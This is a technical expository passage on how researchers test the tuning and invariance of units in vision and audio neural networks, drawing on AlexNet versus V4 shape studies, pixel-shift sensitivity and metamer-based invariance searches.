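The untrained network had no clear tuning, so the architecture alone does not explain the result. The resemblance to the auditory system grew with accuracy during training (ρ = 0.84) and, across 39 architectures, was greater in more accurate networks (ρ = 0.51). With shuffled category labels, the middle layers lost their resemblance but the lower and upper layers kept much of theirs, so a match in those layers is weaker evidence of a link to sound recognition. In some layers, many units also had peaks or notches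 at exactly the same rates, which Koumura and colleagues suspect is an artefact of the convolutions.

They also swept pure tones, recording at each frequency the quietest tone that raised a unit's activation past a threshold. In animals, this threshold curve usually has one sharp trough, at the frequency to which the neuron is most sensitive. Units in the network's first three layers had many troughs, units around the fifth layer had a few major ones, and units in higher layers had no clear pattern. The modulation sweep used noise because a unit with several troughs has no single best tone to modulate.

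Researchers have more recently used tone sweeps to look for *tonotopy*, the orderly arrangement of preferred frequencies across the auditory cortex. AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, adapted a model that handles images, sound and text so that its units lie on a simulated sheet of cortex. They played it sounds of different frequencies and found a smooth map of preferred frequency in the part that processes sound. They had trained the model to make neighbouring units respond alike, so the smoothness was expected. The units' preference for particular frequencies is the more informative result.

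*An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (2026) found no map of sound frequency in TRIBE v2, which predicts human brain responses. The predicted auditory cortex responded strongly to tones, but its preferred frequencies were spread over only 0.141 octaves, a difference of about 10%. The same analysis found a spread of 2.0 octaves in a test case with a map built in, so it could have detected one. The main tones had equal amplitude but not equal perceived loudness, so according to the audit, the shared preference near 1,200 Hz could partly reflect loudness.

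Sweeps can also exaggerate how closely a unit follows a property in ordinary sound. *Feature Encoding in VAE-based Audio Decoders* (2026) measured correlations between single units and musical properties. With synthetic sounds, the average correlation strength was 0.45 for pitch and 0.76 for tempo, but with natural audio it was between 0.20 and 0.31 for all the properties tested. The paper's explanation is that other properties change along with pitch and tempo in real recordings. Correlation can also miss tuning, since a unit whose response peaks symmetrically in the middle of the pitch range would score zero.

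## Testing shape selectivity across positions

Suppose a unit's activation is 10 for shape A and 2 for shape B on the left of its receptive field, and 2 for A and 10 for B on the right. Its preference reverses between the two positions, but its mean response is 6 in both, so a plot of mean response against position is flat and makes the unit look invariant. A later layer that treated a high activation as a sign of shape A would be wrong whenever a shape appeared on the right.

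A second unit responds to shapes A and B with 10 and 2 on the left, and with 5 and 1 on the right. Its mean response halves, but it prefers A by the same ratio in both positions. Physiologists who call a V4 cell position-invariant usually mean a cell like this one. To tell the two units apart, an experimenter has to present several shapes at each position and compare the pattern of responses as well as the average.

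In 2018, Pospisil and colleagues tested whether units in AlexNet prefer particular pieces of outline, as many V4 cells do, and whether the units keep that preference when the shapes change position.

### Fitting the curvature model

Pospisil and colleagues presented 362 images to all 22,096 distinct units in AlexNet. The images showed 51 closed shapes from the V4 experiments, each at up to eight rotations.

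Pospisil and colleagues compared the units with two sets of V4 recordings. Pasupathy and Connor had tested 109 neurons with the whole shape set, but tested each neuron with only two shapes at other positions. For the position test, Pospisil and colleagues therefore used 39 neurons from a 2016 study, which tested neurons with up to 56 shapes at three to five positions each.

Pospisil and colleagues fitted each unit with the model that Pasupathy and Connor had used for V4, known as the angular position and curvature model. It is a product of two Gaussians, and its prediction for shape i is

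Rᵢ = k · maxⱼ [exp(−(cᵢⱼ − μc)² / 2σc²) · exp(−(aᵢⱼ − μa)² / 2σa²)]

The term cᵢⱼ is the curvature of the jth piece of the outline, and aᵢⱼ is that piece's angle around the shape's centre. The unit responds most strongly to curvature μc at angle μa, and σc and σa set how quickly its response falls off on either side. The constant k scales the response, which depends only on the best-matching piece of the outline.

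The best fit for Conv2-113, a unit in the second convolutional layer, had μc = 1.0, σc = 0.39, μa = 135° and σa = 23°. According to this fit, the unit responds most strongly to a sharp point at the upper left. The predicted response to a sharp point at 135° is the maximum, k. If the same point sits 45° away, the second Gaussian lowers the prediction to 15% of k. For a gentle bulge with a curvature of 0.3 at 135°, the prediction is 20% of k.

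To find the best fit for each unit, Pospisil and colleagues tried 16 values of each of the four parameters, or 65,536 combinations, and kept the one whose predictions correlated best with the unit's responses. For Conv2-113 the correlation was 0.78, so the model accounts for about 61% of the variation across the 362 images. The eight shapes that drove the unit most all have a sharp point at the upper left. The fitted angular width of 23° was the narrowest they tried, so the unit's real tuning may be narrower.

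In every layer from the second onward, the median correlation was somewhat higher than the V4 neurons' median of 0.48. But correcting for noise in the recordings raised the V4 median above that of every layer.

In an untrained AlexNet, only about 14% of units had a correlation above 0.5, and none came close to the best trained units. Pospisil and colleagues also shuffled each trained unit's responses among the shapes and fitted the model again. They report that 99% of the shuffled units had correlations below 0.07, while 99% of the original units were above that value.

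That threshold is surprisingly low. Shuffling 362 responses and comparing them with a single fixed prediction gives correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.05, so about 9% of them should exceed 0.07. The best of 65,536 predictions should exceed 0.07 far more often. The figure may be a misprint, or it may describe something other than the best fit. The conclusion probably still holds, since even a threshold three times as high would be far below the correlation for a typical trained unit.

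### Comparing responses at two positions

Let p₀ be the list of a unit's responses to all the shapes at the centre of its receptive field, and p_d the list when every shape has moved d pixels to one side. The *position-correlation function* is the correlation between the two lists, plotted against d:

ρ(d) = Cov(p₀, p_d) / (SD(p₀) · SD(p_d))

With the left position as the reference, the unit with the reversed preference has a correlation of −1 on the right, and the unit whose responses halve has a correlation of 1. With only two shapes, the correlation can only be −1 or 1, which is one reason to use many shapes.

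Pospisil and colleagues plot this function together with the size of the response at each position. For artificial units, they measure size as the square root of the summed squared responses rather than the mean, because negative responses could cancel positive ones. A unit that outputs 5 for a blank image would still have a large value on this measure when the shapes are outside its receptive field, so it is safer to subtract the blank response first.

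In one of the V4 neurons, moving the shapes by a sixth of the receptive field's diameter weakened the responses but hardly changed their pattern, which had a correlation of 0.97 with the pattern at the central position. By contrast, when the shapes are 13 pixels left of centre, Conv2-113's aggregate response is still 87% of the maximum, but the correlation is nearly zero, which means that the unit responds to a largely unrelated set of shapes.

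To summarize a whole receptive field in one number, Pospisil and colleagues define a *translation-invariance score*:

TI = Σ Cov(pᵢ, pⱼ) / Σ SD(pᵢ) · SD(pⱼ)

Both sums run over all pairs of different positions i and j. The score is 1 if the responses at every position are scaled copies of one pattern, and 0 if the patterns are unrelated.

The score differs from a simple average of correlations because positions where the unit responds weakly count for less. Suppose a unit's responses have a standard deviation of 4 at two positions and 0.4 at a third, near the edge of its receptive field. The patterns at the first two positions match perfectly, and the pattern at the edge is unrelated to both. The three correlations are 1, 0 and 0, which average 0.33, while the score is 16 / (16 + 1.6 + 1.6), or 0.83.

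Conv2-113 has a fairly high score of 0.70 even though its correlation falls almost to zero, partly because the score includes only positions where every shape fits inside the receptive field. AlexNet's kernel sizes and step sizes give Conv2 units a receptive field 51 pixels wide. The largest shape is 32 pixels wide, so the score covers shifts of about 10 pixels in either direction, and most pairs of positions in that range are less than 13 pixels apart. At a shift of 13 pixels, the widest shapes extend about 3 pixels beyond the field, so clipping may also account for some of the drop in correlation. The full position-correlation function is therefore worth publishing alongside the score.

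### What the units respond to in photographs

Pospisil and colleagues next looked at which of 50,000 ImageNet photographs most strongly activated the units that were most V4-like, and traced each response back to the parts of the image that contributed most. Conv2-113 responded most to lines at one orientation and was suppressed most by texture roughly perpendicular to those lines. The shapes that activated it most have long edges leading to the point at the upper left, and the unit was responding to those edges.

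The curvature model had described the unit's responses to the shapes quite accurately but identified the wrong feature. A sweep of straight lines would probably have revealed the mistake. There was already evidence of it in the position test, because a unit that detects a line in one part of its receptive field will respond to different shapes as their positions change.

Units in deeper layers responded to more recognizable parts of objects:

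| Unit | Curvature fit (r) | TI score | Photographs that drive it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conv2-113 | 0.76 | 0.70 | Lines at one orientation |
| Conv3-156 | 0.67 | 0.79 | Lower borders of light objects, especially dog paws |
| Conv5-144 | 0.65 | 0.89 | Upward points such as wolf ears and steeples |
| FC7-3591 | 0.78 | 0.89 | Starfish and upright, rabbit-like ears |
| FC8-271 | 0.73 | 0.91 | Its output category, red wolf |

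(The study gives slightly different values for some units in different places, including 0.76 and 0.78 for Conv2-113.) Of the three convolutional units in the table, photographs show that the one with the best curvature fit is a line detector. The quality of the fit is evidently a poor guide to whether curvature drives a unit's response.

A good fit does not show that a unit is selective for one side of a shape. Conv3-334, with a correlation of 0.73, responds to circular objects. Its fit has an angular width of 171°, the largest in the search. With a Gaussian that wide, a piece of outline on the side opposite the preferred angle still gets more than half the full response.

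### How the result changes with depth

Translation-invariance scores rise steeply with depth, while fits to the curvature model improve only modestly. In the second convolutional layer, the average correlation falls off far more quickly than the response does as the shapes move. By the fourth, the two fall off together. In FC7, the second-to-last layer, the correlation barely drops even when the shapes move by more than their own width. Median scores reach or exceed those of the V4 neurons only in the last four layers, Conv5 to FC8.

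The average correlation in the fourth layer also has small ripples eight pixels apart. Neighbouring units in the second layer are also eight pixels apart, so a shift of eight pixels moves the shapes from one grid point to the next, while a shift of four leaves them halfway between.

Pospisil and colleagues made these measurements with horizontal shifts, then repeated them with vertical shifts. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.79 across units. They used the same 32-pixel shapes throughout, although receptive fields grow with depth. Shape size can affect the layer at which a trend appears. Kalfas, Vinken and Vogels (2018), in *Representations of regular and irregular shapes by deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared AlexNet and two deeper networks, VGG-16 and VGG-19, with neurons in the macaque's inferior temporal cortex. When they halved the size of their shapes, the resemblance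 to the neurons began at earlier layers of the networks.

The most V4-like unit overall, FC7-3591, scored 0.77 for curvature and 0.91 for position. The highest V4 scores are 0.80 and 0.97, but they come from different neurons in separate studies, so these data don't show whether any single V4 neuron scores that highly on both.

The deepest units also respond weakly to the shapes. For the ten most V4-like units in each layer, Pospisil and colleagues divided the response to the best photograph by the response to the best shape. The average ratio was about 2 in Conv2 to Conv4, between 4 and 5 in FC6 and FC7, and more than 8 in FC8. A ratio above 1 is likely because there were 50,000 photographs and only 362 shapes, but that imbalance is the same in every layer, so it doesn't readily explain why the ratio rises in deeper layers. Only two of these units, both in Conv4, responded more strongly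 to their best shape, the large white circle, than to any photograph.

These results make it hard to choose a V4-like unit. The early units fit the curvature model but lose their shape preference when the shapes move, while the late units keep their preference but curvature explains only a small part of their responses. Pospisil and colleagues recommend units in Conv3 to Conv5 as models of V4.

### Whether convolution guarantees invariance

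The journal's reviewers doubted that the position result added anything new. Convolutional networks apply the same kernels at every position, so one would expect them to tolerate changes in position. The reviewers wrote that the study seemed to have "to work out the way that it did".

In a reply published with the paper, Pospisil and colleagues point out that the untrained network, like the trained one, applies the same kernels at every position and pools by taking the highest activation among neighbouring units. Yet its translation-invariance scores were far lower, and units in its last three layers rarely reached the median score of the same layers after training. Random weights reduced position invariance even more than they reduced the fit to the curvature model.

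Convolution doesn't guarantee that a unit prefers the same shape at every position. Suppose one channel detects shape A and another detects shape B. Each outputs 10 for its own shape, 2 for the other and 0 for a blank area. A unit in the next layer adds the A channel's output on the left to the B channel's output on the right. It gives 10 for A and 2 for B when the shape is on the left, and 2 for A and 10 for B when the shape is on the right. Its preference therefore reverses with position, even though every part of it is convolutional.

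The unit would keep its preference for A only if its weights for the A detector were similar at every position. Training can produce such weights, but the architecture does not require them. In a preliminary analysis, Pospisil and colleagues found that units with more spatially uniform weights tend to have higher scores, though less clearly in higher layers.

The results from the untrained network show that convolution alone does not make the units invariant. A milder version of the objection is that training a network to label objects wherever they appear should make it tolerate changes in position, and the results, if anything, support this version. Finding out how much convolution helps would require a comparison with a network trained on the same photographs without shared kernels.

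Pospisil and colleagues also reply that earlier studies had disagreed about whether invariance grows with depth. The disagreement comes partly from how the studies measured invariance. One study used the width of the region in which a unit responds to its preferred stimulus, but that width doesn't show whether the unit's preference changes.

Kalfas and colleagues ran a similar control on shape selectivity, without moving the shapes. They measured how differently 119 neurons responded to each pair of 64 abstract shapes, did the same for each layer of trained and untrained networks, and correlated the two sets of differences. In the deep convolutional layers, trained networks matched the neurons better than untrained ones, with a correlation of about 0.6 at best. In the early layers, both matched about equally well, so a match there is little evidence of what a network learned in training.

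A unit that passes the position test may still not represent shape as V4 neurons do. A detector for an upward-pointing corner, copied to every position, would keep its preference wherever the shape moved, but it would respond equally to a point on top of one shape and a notch of the same form in the bottom of another. Pasupathy, Popovkina and Kim (2020), in *Visual Functions of Primate Area V4*, describe a neuron that distinguishes such cases, responding strongly to a notch in the right side of a shape and weakly to an identical piece of contour that forms a projection on the left, even when the contrast is reversed. An experimenter could test AlexNet's units with the same pairs of shapes in both contrast polarities.

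### Filled and outlined shapes

The curvature model uses only a shape's outline, so it makes the same prediction for a solid disc and a thin ring of the same size. Pospisil and colleagues used solid white shapes on a black background. A unit that fits the model well might therefore be responding to the boundary, the white area inside it, or both.

The correlation test can also check whether a neuron's shape preferences are the same for filled and outlined shapes. The experimenter presents every shape in both forms at one position and correlates the two lists of responses. A solid disc 32 pixels across covers about 800 pixels, while an outline two pixels thick covers fewer than 200. The outline will often produce weaker responses for that reason alone, but scaling all the responses by the same factor doesn't change the correlation.

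The same group had already compared how V4 neurons respond to filled and outlined shapes. Popovkina (2017), in *Neural encoding of object properties and task-dependent changes in primate visual area V4*, found that most neurons responded differently when the interior was missing, which models based only on boundaries fail to predict. According to the review by Pasupathy and colleagues, many neurons that distinguish between filled shapes respond weakly and unselectively to outlines, and others do the reverse.

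More recent recordings gave more mixed results. *Neural Encoding of Edge and Surface Properties in Macaque Visual Area V4*, a 2026 thesis from the same university, tested 154 neurons in one macaque with 73 shapes in five versions: solid, slightly blurred inside, heavily blurred inside, double outline and single outline. It classed 69 neurons as selective for the type of fill. Of these, 71% had significantly similar shape preferences for at least one pair of filled and outlined versions, and 26% showed no significant similarity between any two versions.

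The thesis concludes that shape tuning is broadly preserved across fills, which seems generous. Each neuron had six comparisons between filled and outlined versions, so one significant result is an easy criterion to meet, and the average correlation in these comparisons was only 0.35. However, 35% of the fill-selective neurons were consistent across all ten pairs of versions. It may be more accurate to say that only some V4 neurons keep their shape preference when the fill changes.

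Entezari and Bair (2019) tested blurred versions of the same family of shapes in AlexNet. They found units selective for blur at every level of the network, including some that respond best to a boundary between a sharp region and a blurred one. Blurring an outline does not change its curvature or position, so units can be sensitive to a property of the edge that the curvature model leaves out. Testing outlines in AlexNet would need only another 362 images.

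### Newer models of V4

The curvature model remains a common description of V4. *Integrative characterization of the topography of V4 neural codes using deep learning approaches* (2025) describes many V4 neurons as tuned to curvature at particular positions around a shape's centre, but also lists responses to patterns such as curved gratings, corners and junctions.

One weakness of the formula is that it takes a maximum, so no part of a shape can lower the predicted response. A shape with a sharp point at the upper left gets the same prediction whatever else its outline contains. Pasupathy and Connor had already found that adding a second Gaussian with a negative weight improved the fit. *Learning a Model of Shape Selectivity in V4 Cells* (Mehrani and Tsotsos, 2023) refitted the recordings without limiting the number of parts. In the resulting model, V4 neurons combine several parts from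 across the whole receptive field, and parts that suppress the response contribute about as much as parts that increase it.

If Mehrani and Tsotsos are right, a unit in AlexNet could fit the single-peak model as well as a V4 neuron does, yet differ from the neuron in what suppresses it. They propose new shapes from which an experimenter can remove one part without changing the curvature of the others. These shapes would be equally useful for testing artificial units.

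In 2018, Pospisil and colleagues described units in AlexNet's middle layers as the best available models that could calculate V4's curvature tuning directly from an image. In predicting the responses of the 109 V4 neurons, a single AlexNet unit did better for 53 neurons and the curvature model for 56. The difference was significant for only 21 neurons, and the AlexNet unit did better for 10 of those. The curvature model has five parameters, while the best AlexNet unit was chosen from 22,096 candidates, but testing both on held-out responses kept the comparison fair. In *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex* (2023), Cowley, Stan and colleagues later presented a model that predicts V4 responses about 50% better than earlier models.

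AlexNet may still help explain how such tuning arises. *Shape processing algorithms in V4 derived from neural network models* traces how units in AlexNet's third layer build their responses to shapes from second-layer outputs. The researchers plan to test the resulting hypotheses with recordings from V4, V2 and V1.

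## Finding changes that break an invariance claim

A unit that keeps its shape preference when the shapes move may still lose it when they move and shrink at once. Most sweeps change one property over a limited range, starting from a stimulus that already drives the unit well. A flat tuning curve therefore supports a claim of invariance only for that property, range and starting stimulus.

### Three flat curves and a joint failure

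Imagine a unit whose input is 10 for an upright, centred, full-contrast picture. Turning the picture by 30°, moving it by 8 pixels or halving its contrast each lowers the input by 4. The output follows the input but cannot go below 0 or above 5, so with k changes it is

output = min(5, max(0, 10 − 4k))

| Changes made | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5 |
| Any one | 6 | 5 |
| Any two | 2 | 2 |
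| All three | −2 | 0 |

The unit's response stays at 5 when rotation, position and contrast are each swept separately. A researcher who concluded that the unit ignores all three would be wrong about four of the eight possible combinations.

A single ReLU unit has no upper limit on its output, but two in sequence can create one. The expression max(0, 5 − max(0, 5 − input)) gives exactly the outputs in the table.

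The result for this unit also depends on the range tested and the starting stimulus. If turning the picture reduces the input in proportion to the angle, the output stays at 5 until 37.5° and then falls, reaching 2 at 60°. A sweep that stops at 30° would miss the drop. If the experimenter starts from a fainter picture with an input of 7, any single change lowers the output to 3.

Recording the unit's input instead of its output would reveal the problem, since the first change already lowers the input by 40%. But the saturation may happen in an earlier layer that the experimenter isn't recording, so changing several properties together is safer. With 20 values for each of three properties, separate sweeps take 60 pictures and the full grid takes 8,000, which is still quick for an artificial unit. With ten properties, the grid has about 10 trillion pictures, so the experimenter has to draw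 combinations at random. If 300 random combinations produce no failure, the failure rate among such combinations is below 1% with 95% confidence, though the test can still miss rare failures.

### Early measures of invariance

Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, proposed an early score for artificial units. They count a unit as firing when its activation passes a threshold, which they set so that the unit fires for 1% of random stimuli. They then take stimuli that drive the unit almost as strongly as possible, transform each one in small steps, and calculate

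S = L / G

where L is the share of transformed stimuli for which the unit fires and G is the share of random stimuli, normally 0.01. Dividing by G stops a unit that is always active from scoring well. The highest possible score is about 100.

Goodfellow and colleagues applied the score to gratings and to natural videos. In the second layer of a convolutional network trained without labels, the average score was 95.3 for changes in a grating's phase but only 23.0 for videos of translation. This means the units fired for about 95% of the shifted gratings and 23% of the video frames just before or after a preferred one. Both tests involve movement across the image, so an invariance claim based only on gratings would have been much too strong. Part of the gap may come from the thresholds, because the top 1% of gratings and the top 1% of video patches are different standards.

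The grating test varies one parameter and holds the others at their best values. The saturating unit would therefore get a perfect score for each of its three changes if the threshold were below 5. The score also doesn't measure any loss of activation above the threshold.

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) used ordinary sweeps in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*. They trained a network without labels on frames from 10 million YouTube videos and found a unit that could tell faces from other pictures with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face". They moved and rescaled 10 faces, used another 10 sequences in which a head turned to the side, and plotted the unit's average response to each kind of change. They concluded that the unit was robust to all three changes.

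The translation result is more interesting here than in a convolutional network, because this network does not share weights between positions. But an average over ten faces can hide a failure. If nine faces keep the unit at 10 and the tenth drops it to 0, the average is still 9. The plots also show each change separately, so they do not cover combinations such as a small face that is turned to the side and near the edge of the picture.

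### Shifts of a single pixel

Shifting a photograph by one pixel can change a convolutional network's top answer, although people often assume that these networks ignore small shifts. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) shifted 1,000 photographs by one pixel and found that the top answer changed almost 30% of the time in the worst cases.

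How often a small shift changed the network's answer depended heavily on how the pictures were prepared. For one version of ResNet50, moving a shrunken photograph by one pixel against a black background changed the answer for 29% of pictures. Moving the edges of a crop by one pixel changed it for 14%. The shifts were nearly the same size, so each figure describes the effect of a shift on a particular set of starting pictures.

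These figures describe a network's final answer, but their cause is in its layers. Many convolutional networks subsample, meaning that some layers keep the output at only every second position. Suppose a detector outputs 1 when a feature is exactly at its centre and 0 otherwise. If the layer keeps every position, the channel's outputs sum to 1 wherever the feature is. If it keeps only even positions, the sum is 1 when the feature is on an even pixel and 0 when it is on an odd one.

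A more broadly tuned detector avoids this. Suppose it gives ½, 1 and ½ at three neighbouring positions. The layer keeps the 1 if the feature is on an even pixel and the two halves if it is on an odd pixel, so the sum is 1 either way. Azulay and Weiss use the sampling theorem to give the general condition that the layer must sample at a rate at least twice the highest spatial frequency in the channel's outputs. They report that InceptionResNetV2 subsamples by a total factor of 60 in each direction, so only one shift in 3,600 brings the image back into exact alignment with the sampling grid.

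To fix this, Zhang proposed in 2019 to blur a layer's outputs before subsampling them, which makes the narrow detector behave more like the broad one. Azulay and Weiss found that blurring and training on more shifted copies of each photograph each solved the problem only partly. Such training teaches a network to ignore shifts mainly in pictures that resemble its training set.

Later networks are steadier, though how much steadier depends on the measure. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, moved the crop of a photograph by one pixel, as a slight turn of the camera would. They tested DINOv2, a large vision transformer, in three ways:

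- Its class label stayed the same for 97.6% of random shifts.
- They also used its internal representation to find the most similar picture among 1,300 of the same class. That picture stayed the same for 84.8% of random shifts.
- When they chose the most damaging one-pixel shift for each photograph, the most similar picture stayed the same for only 62.4% of photographs.

A stronger remedy is to rebuild the network so that it filters out fine detail before subsampling, as Michaeli and Soudry (2025) did with a vision transformer in *Alias-Free ViT*. The share of photographs that kept their label after a random whole-pixel shift rose from 91.4% to 99.5%, but training took 487 hours instead of 69. They also tested a method that adapts the sampling grid to each image. It scored 100.0% for whole-pixel shifts but 94.0% for half-pixel shifts, so its invariance to whole-pixel shifts did not extend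 to the shifts in between.

These shifts were cyclic, so pixels pushed off one side reappeared on the other. Shifman and Weiss found that a network built to withstand cyclic shifts still failed on about 11% of photographs when they could choose a realistic one-pixel shift.

In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) replaced the position-dependent final layers of VGG-16 with an average over each channel. This cut the average relative loss under shifts from 0.09 to 0.05. The remaining sensitivity rose and fell periodically with the size of the shift, which they trace to the network's pooling layers.

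Models that answer questions about pictures have the same weakness. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, shifted pictures sideways by up to 16 pixels. At least one of the shifts changed the answer for 19% of pictures in GPT-4o and 17% in Gemini 2.0 Flash, although a typical single shift changed it for only 8% and 7%. Both models are old, but Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, found a similar figure, 16.8%, for the newer and much smaller Qwen3-VL-2B, and larger models in their tests were no more robust.

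*Beyond the Vision Encoder* (2025) is more reassuring. It placed a picture in each cell of a three-by-three grid and compared the output of a model's vision encoder with the picture's caption. In all five models, the match was about equally good in every cell. The results are compatible, because average similarity can hold steady while individual answers change. Wani and colleagues also found that an answer sometimes stays the same while the internal representation changes a lot, especially when they print text over the picture, so a stable answer is poor evidence that any particular unit is invariant.

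### Letting a search choose the change

So far the experimenter has picked the change in advance. They can instead search for any set of pictures that keeps a unit active, then work out what varies among them.

Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, build such a set by maximizing

Σ a(xᵢ) + α Σ log P(xᵢ) + λ · min d(xᵢ, xⱼ)

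The first term is the unit's total activation over the images. The second rewards images that a separate model rates as likely natural pictures. The third is the distance between the two most similar images in the set, measured by their activations in the layer before the unit. Cadena and colleagues raise λ, the reward for variety, as far as they can while keeping the average activation above 90% of the maximum.

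The search rewards the smallest distance between images because a large average distance doesn't guarantee that the images cover the full range of variation. For a phase-invariant unit, maximizing the average could leave half the images at one phase and half at the opposite phase, with nothing in between.

Repeating an ordinary search isn't enough either, because the searches can end at the same image. Cadena and colleagues modelled a complex cell with slightly uneven weights. The cell responded at more than 80% of its maximum to every phase, but most strongly to one. Four of six searches ended at the same best image without the variety term, while adding the term spread the six images evenly over all phases.

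In one layer of VGG-19, the method made the two most similar images at least twice as far apart for every unit, and up to a hundred times for some, while reducing the unit's activation by no more than 10%. Units in a network with random weights did not have this flexibility. Some VGG-19 units responded to a texture regardless of where its elements were, while others responded only to a particular shape in a particular place, though the shape could be slightly distorted. Corresponding layers of ResNet-50 had almost no units that responded to texture in this way, even though both networks were trained on the same photographs, so a claim about invariance in one architecture may not hold for another.

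The 90% rule applies to the average, so a set of six can pass with five images at 100% and one at 40%. The rule also doesn't cover blends of the images. When Cadena and colleagues averaged pairs of images for the texture units, the activation dropped substantially.

A *model metamer* is a synthetic image that produces nearly the same activations as a photograph throughout a chosen layer, so it tests the whole layer at once. In Wang and Ponce's terms, it lies where the level sets of all the layer's units intersect. Feather and colleagues showed in 2023 that metamers from the late layers of standard networks are unintelligible to people and to other networks, according to *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025). Metamers from networks trained on images altered to mislead them (adversarial training) were much easier to recognize.

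An unintelligible metamer is a counterexample to the claim that a network ignores only what people ignore, but it is a good one only if the match is close. Tausani and colleagues made their own late-layer metamers from a standard ResNet50. Other standard networks, choosing among 12 categories, recognized 31% of them. In the layer they were meant to match, these metamers were on average 357 from their photographs, while two photographs from the same category are typically 385 apart. Such a loose match is weak evidence about what the layer ignores. In the adversarially trained network the distance was about 8, compared with 239 for two photographs, and other standard networks recognized 99% of the metamers.

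### Stretch-and-Squeeze

Metamers stay as close as possible to a photograph inside the network. Tausani and colleagues developed a method, Stretch-and-Squeeze, that moves as far away as possible while holding one unit's activation steady. It looks for an image x that makes two quantities small:

stretch = −‖r(x) − r(x\*)‖

squeeze = |a(x) − a(x\*)|

Here x\* is a reference image and a is the unit's activation. The list r(x) describes the image at some earlier stage, either as pixels or as the activations of a layer. Because of the minus sign, making the first quantity small pushes x away from the reference. Making the second small keeps the activation where it was. The search runs as follows:

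1. A search like Xiao and Kreiman's produces an optimized image, which becomes the reference x\*.
2. The program draws 50 random lists of 4,096 numbers, and an image generator turns each list into a picture.
3. The program measures both quantities for every picture. One picture beats another if it is at least as good on both and better on one. Where neither beats the other, the picture with the activation closer to the reference ranks higher.
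4. The best 30% guide the choice of the next 50 lists. The search runs for up to 500 rounds, but stops early once 90% of the pictures activate the unit at least as strongly as the best of about 1.2 million photographs.

Ranking pictures this way means that nobody has to set an exchange rate between distance and activation, as λ does in the earlier method.

Tausani and colleagues ran the search ten times for each of 77 output units in an adversarially trained ResNet50, with r(x) as the pixels. The resulting "invariant" images lowered the activation by 34% on average (standard deviation 11%). Their average pixel distance from the reference was 271, far more than the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs.

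For comparison, they rotated, shifted and rescaled the reference images by increasing amounts. Most tests of invariance use these *affine* transformations. Even the most extreme transformed images were closer to the reference in pixel distance than the images from the search, but they lowered the activation considerably more. The units evidently tolerate some changes that a standard sweep would never include.

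Pixel distance favours changes in brightness and contrast over rotation, however. The images have 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values between 0 and 1, so the largest possible distance, between a black picture and a white one, is 388. A distance of 271 corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 0.70 per value, which is possible only if much of the picture turns from dark to light or the reverse. Tausani and colleagues found that stretching in pixels mainly altered brightness and contrast. A rotation mostly rearranges existing pixels, so it is unlikely to produce such a large distance. The comparison is good evidence that the units tolerate large changes in brightness, but it does not compare rotation and brightness fairly.

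Stretching at other stages produced different changes. The images varied mostly in texture and colour when r(x) came from a middle layer, and in viewpoint or the number of objects when it came from a late layer.

The method can search directly for failures if the two objectives are reversed, so that the picture stays close to the reference while the activation changes as much as possible. This lowered the activation by 111% on average, to below zero, at a pixel distance of 72. The same units had kept about two thirds of their activation at almost four times that distance, so the size of a change is a poor guide to how much it will affect a unit's activation.

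Tausani and colleagues also tested whether people could recognize the invariant images. This time the references were photographs from 12 categories, such as goldfish, candle and cup. Twenty-five people each judged 540 pictures, which included the original photographs and optimized images as controls. Each picture appeared for 50 milliseconds, followed by a short blank and a burst of visual noise. The person then chose one of the 12 categories.

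People recognized the images from the adversarially trained network more often than those from the standard one. For the adversarially trained network, recognition was best when the search had stretched the pixels and got worse with deeper layers. For the standard network, the images from the late layer were the easiest to recognize. Other adversarially trained networks, given the same 12 choices, showed a similar pattern:

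| Where the search stretched | Images from the standard network | Images from the adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 22% recognized | 94% recognized |
| Middle layer | 26% | 86% |
| Late layer | 64% | 89% |

Guessing would give about 8%. If an image keeps a "cup" unit active but nobody sees a cup in it, "cup detector" is at best an incomplete description of the unit. People saw each image for only 50 milliseconds, though, and might recognize more of them with a longer look.

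Failing to find a counterexample is weaker evidence for an invariance claim than finding one is against it. The image generator may not be able to produce the image that would break the claim, and a unit with several peaks may behave differently around each. Running the search from several references and random starts helps but cannot rule out every exception.

### How large a drop to allow

Whether a 34% drop still counts as invariance depends on what the activation is compared with. Most of these images would fail Cadena and colleagues' 90% rule. Tausani and colleagues compare them with photographs, and report that most of the invariant images activate their unit more strongly than 99.9% of photographs do. Some still fall short of the best photograph. In the adversarially trained network, 63% of the pixel searches ended without meeting the stopping rule, and the images from those searches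 produced, on average, 85% of the best photograph's activation.

There is a reasonable case for using photographs as the standard, because an optimized image can drive a unit far beyond its normal range. For example, the activation of Xiao and Kreiman's goldfish unit for its optimized image could fall by 34% and still be 18% higher than its activation for the best photograph.

A more useful standard is whether the unit still separates the stimuli it is supposed to tell apart. Suppose a unit's response is 10 to cups and 3 to bowls, the next-strongest stimulus. If a change lowers the response to cups by 34%, to 6.6, it is still well above the response to bowls. If the response to bowls were 8, the same drop would put cups below bowls. A claim only about the ranking of stimuli can allow a larger drop, provided the responses to all of them fall together.

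With a mean drop of 34% and a standard deviation of 11%, a few units probably lose more than half their activation, so experimenters should report the largest drop alongside the mean. The tolerance also has a practical lower limit. Heatmaps for curve detectors contain thin streaks, so a tolerance smaller than the jump across a streak would reject the unit before any change that matters. Experimenters should choose the tolerance before running the sweep, because afterwards it is easy to find one that the unit passes.

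### Wording the claim

A defensible claim names the property, its range, the starting stimuli, the tolerance and the joint changes that the experimenter tested. One form of words is:

> When we start from [stimuli] and vary [property] over [range], the unit's activation stays within [tolerance] of its starting value. When we make [joint changes], the largest drop in activation is [amount].

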